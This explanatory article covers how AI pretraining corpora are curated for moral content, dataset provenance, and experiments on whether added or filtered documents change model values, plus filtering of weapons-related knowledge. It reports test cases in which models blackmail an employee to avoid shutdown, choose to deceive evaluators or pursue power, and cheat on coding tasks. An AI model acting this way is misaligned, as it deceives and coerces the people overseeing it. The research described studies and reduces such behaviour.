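# Curating AI training data for moral content, and the rules on dataset provenance

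## What is moral content in training data, and what does curating it involve?

Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting how passages of text continue. Developers train them on a very large collection of text called a corpus. A corpus usually consists mostly of web pages, but also includes books, academic papers and computer code. People wrote much of this text to praise, blame, advise or persuade one another. Moral content is text that states, argues for, shows or assumes a view of how people should act. Curation is any deliberate choice about the corpus, such as leaving out a website or including an encyclopedia more than once.

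*Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "moral". In the normative sense, morality means the principles that should govern conduct. In the descriptive sense, it means whatever code a society, group or person holds. About two-thirds of the 92 papers on morality in language technology that it surveyed did not define their terms. Moral content is a descriptive category, so it includes a racist pamphlet as well as a sermon on charity. Deciding which of the two a model should learn from, and how much, is a normative question.

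### From a web page to a model

Suppose a newspaper's website carries an advice column in which a reader has learned that a friend's husband is having an affair, and asks whether to tell her. What a model learns from the column depends on a long series of decisions by the model's developer, and few developers publish these decisions. Even the strongest models that anyone can download usually come without their data, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a publicly funded Swiss model. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is an exception. Its report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes the corpus in enough detail to trace how the column would be handled at each step.

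The process starts with Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The Olmo developers took 104 of its snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. Their software stripped out layout code and checked each page's address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It then discarded pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents, though they would probably not remove an ordinary newspaper column.

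The developers then removed duplicates, since the same page appears in several snapshots and other sites may have reprinted it. Removing exact duplicates cut the collection from about 38.8 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Next they removed near-duplicates, keeping the most recent version of each, and finally long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents.

The next step is quality filtering, which relies on classifiers, programs that assign text to categories, usually with a score. One classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics, including politics and adult content, and another scored its quality. "Quality" has a narrow meaning here, because the classifier's examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, while its examples of poor text came from a general sample of the web. An advice column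 might score well because of its question-and-answer form, regardless of what it advises.

Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. The developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on skills such as question answering, mathematics and code, and calculated which mixture should do best on average. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science and software than the raw web does, so the share of other topics had to shrink. That presumably included a lot of moral writing, though no test measured it. The developers also repeated high-scoring pages. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times, so the column could be dropped at this stage or included seven times.

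The finished mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three-quarters of an English word. About 76% of the tokens came from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs, and most of the rest were code and mathematics. Only about one in eighty crawled web documents, counting duplicates, contributed any text. Apertus 1.0, the predecessor of the Swiss model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages.

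Training on this mixture is called pretraining. The model predicts each next token in the text, and the training program adjusts the model slightly wherever the prediction was off. Midtraining follows, a shorter stage with higher-quality data. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more that included long documents. These stages produce a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model first imitates example conversations, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then is trained on tasks where a program or another model scores its answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for another fully open model.

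### Kinds of moral content

Moral content has no shelf of its own in a corpus. It takes at least six forms:

- explicit argument, such as an essay contending that eating meat is wrong
- everyday judgement, such as a forum user telling a stranger that he owes his sister an apology
- fiction, such as a novel in which a swindler prospers and his honest brother does not
- law and scripture, such as a statute that punishes theft or a commandment that forbids it
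- abuse, such as a post that calls an ethnic group vermin
- writing about AI itself, such as a film synopsis in which a computer kills its crew to avoid being switched off

Nobody seems to have measured the share of each, because developers sort text by source, topic or harm and seldom by its moral character. Only partial figures exist. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that Reddit supplied 2.9% of the tokens in an older open corpus, and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books supplied 0.2%. Dedicated legal collections made up 1.7% of the text in the early stages of Apertus 1.5. These figures understate the real amounts, since ordinary web pages also contain stories, quarrels and statutes.

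Two other studies estimated how much pretraining data is abusive and how much discusses AI. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of the Olmo 3 corpus and treated documents holding 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data with a blocklist meant to catch discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human beings. Blocklists are imprecise, and this one probably caught much text that has little to do with how AI systems behave. The relevant writing ranges from science fiction to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers.

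### Depicting a wrong and endorsing it

A history of a lynching and a pamphlet calling for one share much of their vocabulary, but the history describes a wrong and the pamphlet endorses it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by this difference, labelling a page "topical" if it discusses a harm and "toxic" if it promotes one. Clinical guidance on eating disorders is topical, while a forum that encourages anorexia is toxic. Similarly, an article on why some people think the Earth is flat is topical, while a page spreading false health claims is toxic.

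One study used a commercial language model to label three million pages. It found that toxic pages, which promote harm, made up 4.1% of a Common Crawl sample, and topical pages, which discuss harm, made up 3.4%. In FineWeb, a public dataset that had already been filtered, the figures were 3.9% and 10.6%. Pages discussing harm outnumbered pages promoting it by nearly three to one in FineWeb, so a filter that could not tell the two apart would mostly remove discussion.

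Philosophers draw a related distinction between using an expression and mentioning it. A moderator who reports deleting a comment that called a group dumb mentions the insult without using it. Systems that miss this distinction end up suppressing people who argue against hate speech (*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, 2024).

Fiction is harder to sort. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which a base model continues a story. A woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. The passage shows a small betrayal, but nobody in it says whether the colleague was wrong.

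The distinction may also not survive training, even where a human reader would see it at once. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained existing models on documents that told a false story while flagging it as false, such as one in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Averaged over a set of such claims, the rate at which a model answered as if the claim were true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Presenting the documents as fictitious did not prevent the effect, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. These were factual claims, so the result does not show that a novel condemning cruelty teaches cruelty, but it gives reason to doubt that an author's disapproval determines what a model learns from a text.

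### The operations of curation, and who carries them out

According to GenLaw, a group that studies generative AI and the law, dataset creators first pick whole sources and then apply automatic filters to individual documents. They can use six operations within and around those steps. Minder and colleagues note that researchers have already tried removing, rewriting and tagging harmful text, and adding text about good conduct.

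| Operation | What the curator does | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Admits some sources or pages and passes over others | Xu and colleagues admit a new text source only if it is public, passes a licence review and improves a small test model |
| Remove (filtering) | Deletes text already collected | Ettinger and colleagues drop pages from known adult sites |
| Label | Attaches a category, score or warning to a text | Ettinger and colleagues sort pages by topic and quality |
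| Rewrite | Has a model rephrase existing text | Ettinger and colleagues turn posts from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions |
| Upsample | Gives a kind of text a larger share by repeating it or adding more of it | Ettinger and colleagues repeat the highest-scoring web pages |
| Add | Puts in new text, often synthetic documents, which a model writes | Tice and colleagues add stories and articles about AI systems that behave well |

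The developer's data team formally makes the choices, but in practice much of the work is done before that team begins. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a small model for phones and similar devices. Its developers used three large web datasets that other groups had already filtered, and trained no quality classifier of their own, so they relied on those groups' judgments of what counts as good text. All three datasets derive from Common Crawl, and removing duplicates, mostly between these datasets, shrank the whole pool by 11.6%.

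Curators use software to decide which pages to keep, because nobody could read the billions of documents in a modern corpus. GenLaw adds that testing every curatorial choice by experiment would cost too much, so many choices are made without much validation. The goal can also be unclear. A model trained without toxic text might not produce any, but it might also do badly at summarising an article that contains some.

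### Why work on the corpus at all?

Post-training is cheaper than pretraining and directly targets an assistant's behavior, so it seems the natural place to shape values. *Value Drifts* (2025) supports that view. It traces models' stances through post-training and finds that training on example conversations gives a model strong, lasting values. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changes those values little, because the paired answers in common datasets hardly differ in the values they express. When researchers deliberately widened that difference, the model's values changed.

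Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns during pretraining to imitate a wide range of characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is right, the pretraining corpus supplies the material from which developers make the assistant's character, which is a reason to start shaping that character before post-training.

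*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using a psychological theory that divides moral concern into five areas, such as care and fairness. The base models already represent all five separately, and post-training alters those representations selectively. But a model can represent a moral distinction without favoring one side of it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matches phrases in an earlier Olmo model's moral reasoning to its training data and finds most of the matches in the high-volume web text. A matching phrase does not prove that the page caused the answer, and the matches were more common in the reasoning than in the final verdicts.

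Scale and durability are also reasons to curate pretraining data. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. Minder and colleagues worry that values added in post-training may be "a thin overlay" that further training or a clever prompt can remove. Controlled experiments that vary the pretraining text have begun to test this. Curation also matters when a developer releases a base model, as the Olmo team does, because anyone can post-train it, and the pretraining corpus is then the only part of the model's training that the original developer controlled.

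The two approaches are compatible. People also choose the example conversations used in post-training, so the same questions arise there on a smaller scale.

### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, on what terms a developer obtained it, and how it was later changed. For each dataset in Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues reviewed the original source, the exact version, the declared licence and any smaller datasets it contains. They publish the resulting list. The Apertus 1.0 release also included documentation that followed the template of the EU AI Act, one of the laws that now require some disclosure.

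Applying a rule about content depends on a record of where the material came from, because most rules refer to something the text itself doesn't show. Excluding a website requires each page's address, and using only text whose owners permit it requires the owner and the terms. The Apertus developers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may not collect, and they apply it retroactively. If a site opts out this year, they also drop copies from earlier crawls. They could not do this for some image datasets, which contained only the address of the service hosting each picture, or just the name of another dataset, and not the page where the picture appeared. The developers recorded that opt-out filtering was technically unavailable for those datasets.

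Poor records can also keep a developer from training on the data it chose. The first training run of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model silently left out the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The corpus was spread across staff members' personal directories with no single list of its parts, and the launch program found only some of them. The model got worse at handling text, and the team, which had also set the learning rate too high, started again. If the missing data had been texts chosen for their moral content, ordinary performance tests might not have revealed the gap.

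Curation therefore raises three questions. Does the choice of text change a finished model's behavior enough to matter? Who may require a developer to make particular choices, when people disagree about what is right and the law already limits what anyone may collect? And who outside the developer can check that the corpus is what the developer says it is?

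## Does changing the training text change a model's values?

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, seize power or turn on their makers. A model trained on this text might learn to predict such behavior from an AI, and then behave that way itself once a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means acting against what developers and users intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

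Testing the hypothesis is a convenient way to learn whether curation can shape values, because researchers can change what a corpus contains about AI and leave the rest alone. Such changes have a large effect on how a base model answers simple questions, but their effect on a finished assistant's behavior is much less certain. The laboratories that have tried the method on larger models report conflicting results, and a small amount of contrary post-training can undo the method's effect.

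### The Alignment Pretraining study

Tice and colleagues compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by commercial standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion. The four training corpora were meant to differ only in what they contained about AI.

The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI. The list flagged any page with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any page that paired a word for an intelligent machine with a hostile one, such as "robot" with "kills". They replaced the flagged text, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, by repeating text that had passed. They trained the remaining two models on unfiltered text plus synthetic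 documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. In one model's documents AI systems misbehave, and in the other's they behave well.

The researchers based the documents on the test questions. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a collection of blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts on AI safety, and had it write 2,671 questions about the dangers discussed there. For each question, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and does the right thing, and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film synopses. Those about good conduct often explained why the AI turned down the tempting option. Another 1,503 questions came from an AI safety textbook. The researchers generated no documents for these, so that they could see whether any effect carried over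 to situations the documents didn't cover.

Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can build one that is faithful to the goals the developers specified, or one that is loyal to the model's own values but appears to evaluators to meet the specification. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as survival or more resources. The researchers put every question in eight formats, half of them with the options swapped, and averaged the results.

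The table shows the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers gave all the models the same post-training and a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| What the corpus contained about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
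|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (unfiltered) | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most writing about AI removed (filtered) | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data lacked the relevant considerations, whereas the aligned documents included them explicitly. With the aligned documents already in the training data, filtering lowered the base model's rate on article questions from 9% to 4%, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training.

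The post-training used about 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one given aligned documents from 36 percentage points to 25. Without the system prompt, the rates were 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the one given aligned documents. The latter had therefore got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in the post-training data, which dealt with toxic or dangerous requests from users and hardly at all with an AI's own deceit or pursuit of power.

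Surprisingly, the model given misaligned documents throughout training ended up making misaligned choices 21% of the time, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. Seeing many examples of bad conduct may make it easier for a model to learn what to avoid during post-training. But a model given the misaligned documents only in midtraining finished at 42%, worse than the unfiltered one. In the model that had them from the start, the rate of misaligned choices fell early in midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain this.

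The timing result has more practical use because a developer could try the method on an existing base model. Aligned documents added only in midtraining still brought the final rate down to 14%. In another version, the researchers trained the finished base model on one billion extra tokens, half of them aligned documents, and the final rate was 9%. That matched the model trained on aligned documents throughout, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which is about compassion, suggests that late text might count for more because what a model learns last may be more salient. It also allows that mixing such text in from the beginning could have a stronger effect.

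Models trained with the aligned documents scored somewhat lower on seven standard tests of ability. After post-training, their average score was 45% when the researchers added the documents throughout and 47% when they added them late, compared with 49% without them. With documents throughout, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense, but did not change on instruction-following. The researchers trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a run, so nobody knows how much of the difference is due to chance.

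### What a two-choice test can show

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to random choice than to a preference for misaligned actions. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position, which pulls its average across both option orders towards 50%. This may explain some of its gap with the filtered model.

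The versions with documents added late are better evidence. They started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered version, and their answers moved far from 50% in both directions, even on the textbook questions. It seems safe to conclude that the documents caused the change.

It is harder to tell from the answers what the model values. A model this small can't carry out the long tasks that would show whether its actions match its answers. The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues rightly take this as proof that the questions are clear. But it also means that a model can score well just by predicting which answer a well-behaved AI would give and giving it.

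The documents were also very close to the test. The textbook questions were new, but the same model had written them, in the same format and on many of the same themes. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report trying two collections of ordinary stories instead. One rewrote out-of-copyright fiction to include a kind AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast artificial companion. The other consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the tailored documents. This may be partly because much of the text in fiction is about plot and scenery, but the researchers concede that the main reason may be the tailored documents' similarity to the test.

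Ordinary training can also produce similar scores. Two standard Olmo models of about the same size, trained without any of these documents, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time with the same system prompt. Both are more capable than the study's models, and Olmo 3 had a fuller version of the same post-training. The aligned documents may therefore have provided a benefit that longer and better training would provide anyway. We can't tell from this study, because it doesn't compare a larger model with and without the documents.

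The method also did not protect models against later harmful training. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model that had learned from aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

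All of this concerns how AI systems should behave, which is a small part of morality. The researchers also gave their models personality questionnaires, with questions such as whether it is acceptable to ruin a rival's business in revenge. Before post-training, the model given aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but differed little on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure. Post-training removed most of the differences. So the documents taught the models how an AI behaves when it could deceive its overseers, but there is little sign that they taught anything about honesty between friends.

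### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the closest thing to a replication of the Tice study at a commercial laboratory. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the study's aligned documents and another on 230,000 of its misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens each, and left a third copy unchanged. All three then went through post-training on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training, which might have masked a difference.

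On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were narrower than in the smaller models and their scores were much better overall. That order did not hold on the other tests. On most of the conversation tests, the two trained copies did about equally well, and both matched or beat the untouched copy. The copy trained on misaligned documents did best on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, while the copy trained on aligned documents did best on a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as a test of cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly.

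The OpenAI researchers suggest that reading about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the stories end. That would also fit the odd result in the smaller models, where misaligned documents sometimes left a model better behaved. OpenAI tried only one kind of document, in one amount and at one stage, and says that other kinds might generalize better. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the most optimistic reading of the original study, because the same documents changed the same multiple-choice answers but the change did not carry over to behavior.

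### Documents about a model's intended character

Anthropic has had more success with text based on its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on synthetic documents that discuss this constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that live up to it.

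Their main test puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him. A model trained on a large set of constitution documents and stories, and then on ordinary conversations, did so 19% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained without these documents. Many of the stories, which were not about blackmail, showed an AI dealing calmly with a difficult conversation and narrating its reasoning and feelings. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

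The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which the model's answers are scored. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the experiments differ in several ways. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good conduct and described the particular assistant that post-training would later produce. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter.

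Kutasov and colleagues also found a cheaper method that uses example conversations instead of documents. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, only lowered the rate to 15%. Examples that included the assistant's ethical reasoning lowered it to 3%. In this post-training work, most of the improvement apparently came from explaining why an action is right. Anthropic has used both methods for every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

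After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think", which suggests the models had not fully absorbed it. Kutasov and colleagues add that the documents are no substitute for good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports training Gemini 3 Flash on invented forum threads, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with certain good traits, and then on conversations in which the assistant showed those traits. The four safety tests included a therapy session with a client who presses the model to endorse a delusion, and a five-turn conversation in which another model tries to provoke a lapse. The conversations improved results on all four tests. The documents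 improved results on most of them, and often added to the effect of the conversations.

Success took many weeks, and several early attempts severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could also list the desired traits when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Repetition in the synthetic text also caused problems. When the team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, it began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each training example had been reasonable on its own. The team's explanation is that a model shown a trait in thousands of situations that call for it may learn to show it in every situation. The lesson applies to any curator who adds a lot of text praising one virtue.

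### How easily post-training overrides the documents

All these results depend on what comes after the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied this deliberately in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk can either hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which shares work among qualified crews by rules such as favoring those with the fewest voyages that year. Because the world is fictional, a model can't have learned which rule applies from ordinary pretraining text.

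The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens made up of documents about clerks who follow the charter and an equal amount of ordinary text, which the paper describes as its standard recipe. They then gave it 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which of the two motivated the clerk. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined what each model learned from the same examples, which is the effect supporters of the method hope for.

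Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk acted on the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and the profit model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter model could still recall the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

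Changing the post-training method also weakened the effect. In a test with a smaller model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a comparison model when post-training used example answers, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

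The experiment used one artificial setting, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that the leading companies may have better, unpublished methods. But real post-training data comes from many sources, and 2% of it could easily conflict with the values a developer intended. The result also fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that example conversations strongly affect a model's values.

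### Do models revert to what pretraining taught them?

Tice and colleagues cite Ji and others (2025) to support the worry that post-training might wear off. Ji and others reported that models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies they acquired in pretraining. If so, those tendencies would have lasting effects, whether protective or dangerous.

An early version of the Alignment Pretraining study seemed to confirm this, but the result disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with much more data and a slightly different mixture. In December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that they had given their post-trained models further, harmless training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The unfiltered model and the one given misaligned documents returned to the rates of misaligned choices they had shown as base models. In the later version, all the models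 stayed near their post-training rates after about 728 million tokens of further training, and the researchers added a footnote saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The later result doesn't show that aligned documents protect a model, since the unfiltered model also stayed near its post-training rate.

Kutasov and colleagues defend a narrower claim, that a model falls back on pretraining in situations its safety training did not cover. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail test involves an agent using tools. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the training had linked good conduct to one character. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems other than Claude, with no other changes to the training, reduced the misconduct. This is reasonable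 evidence that gaps in safety training matter and that documents can help fill them. The suggestion that the bad behavior came from science fiction is a guess, since the researchers did not trace it to any particular texts.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment. It cites Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be and not like the Terminator. That is true of everyday use, but the same generation of models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Both observations make sense if post-training governs behavior in the situations it covers and pretraining text has more influence elsewhere.

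The ship-dispatch experiment measured how much documents can do outside that coverage. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents describing all seven clauses of the charter, then gave them example assignments that demonstrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly, but so did models that had never seen the documents. On the two clauses without examples, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of compliance from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed stories of clerks applying those two clauses and left only general descriptions of them. A developer who can describe a value but can't demonstrate it can therefore expect documents to help somewhat, but not enough to rely on them alone.

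## How is unwanted text filtered out, and how well does it work?

Tice and colleagues found that removing writing about AI from the corpus worked less well than adding good examples, but their filter was only a list of words. Most of the careful experiments have used filtering to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, out of a model. Filtering has worked better there, and can remove much of that knowledge with little harm to the model's other abilities. There is far less reason to think that it can remove a value.

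### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter in unusual detail. They wanted a model that lacked biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and they tested for that knowledge with fairly harmless questions on neighbouring topics. To build the filter, they started from two sets of papers that experts had already sorted, one on the unwanted topics and one on general biology.

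The filter begins with a keyword blocklist because searching for words takes little compute. A language model searched about 15,000 of the unwanted papers for technical terms that rarely appear in general text. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.

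A classifier then gives each document flagged by the blocklist a score between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents. Dangerous material on the web doesn't always look like a scientific paper, so they had a model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, articles and exams.

The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document is deleted. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, so even a very low score could lead to deletion, and the filter removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. With a threshold of 0.5 it removed 2%. A developer can reduce mistakes by adding another review, for instance by a larger model. To miss as little unwanted text as possible, the developer can instead skip the classifier and delete every document the blocklist flags, as the researchers did in their stricter version.

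Finally, the researchers replaced the deleted text with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Without replacements, the model would have trained on less data and perhaps on less science. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Commercial developers reveal much less about their filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of sexual content and personal data, and promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in the future. It gives no thresholds or error rates.

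### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of mistake a filter can make. Precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Recall is the share of all unwanted documents that the filter removed.

Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents, of which 5 million (0.5%) are unwanted. A classifier catches 90% of the unwanted documents and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones.

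| | Unwanted documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.5 million | 19.9 million |
| Kept | 500,000 | 975.1 million |

The classifier removed 90% of the unwanted documents (its recall), but only 18% of the documents it removed were unwanted (its precision). Precision is this low even though the classifier isn't especially bad, because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones by 199 to 1 and a small error rate among them produces many errors.

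A second review improves precision but lowers recall. Suppose another classifier, with the same error rates but independent errors, checks the 24.4 million flagged documents, and the developer deletes only those that both classifiers flag. The number of harmless documents lost falls from 19.9 million to about 400,000, and precision rises to 91%. But the number of unwanted documents left in the corpus nearly doubles, to 950,000. In practice, classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

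O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on a labelled test set and found 98% recall and 44% precision. More than a third of the documents in that set were unwanted, a far higher share than on the web, so precision on the real corpus was probably lower.

The effect of losing harmless documents depends on how much text the developer has to spare. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but larger ones, given enough passes over the data, did best with no filter. The researchers estimate that having no filter would also be best for a 240-trillion-token crawl at around 10^30 computing operations, far more than any training run so far has used. The result suggests that a filter's mistaken deletions will do more damage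 as developers run short of text, but it doesn't show that dangerous text is worth keeping, because the filters in this study select for language or quality.

Unwanted documents that a filter misses can also cause problems. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The filter's benefit shrank quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

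They propose a method that is less affected by such errors. It reserves a small part of the model for text that a classifier has flagged, and deletes that part after training. Stories that the classifier missed also mostly changed the reserved part, so deleting it removed much of what the model had learned from them. When they used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off than filtering, though general learning was about 6% slower.

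### Two experiments with dangerous knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2025) describes an experiment in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting this information, from matching names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document. Sonnet did best on their test documents, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

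They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. The filtered text came from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of documents. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic reports. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code did not drop significantly.

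The result is real but modest. The unfiltered model had learned so little about the subject that the experiment provides little evidence about models that have learned a lot.

Chen and colleagues also had Sonnet recheck the documents that the smaller classifier had flagged. This filter failed. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the weapons test than models trained with no filter, even though Sonnet had ranked first as a classifier. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a model had written, were unlike real web pages. A classifier's score on a convenient test set is therefore a poor guide to the effect of filtering with it.

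O'Brien and colleagues ran a larger experiment, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Tice and colleagues later took their unfiltered model from this study. The stricter filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining ones. The milder filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in midtraining.

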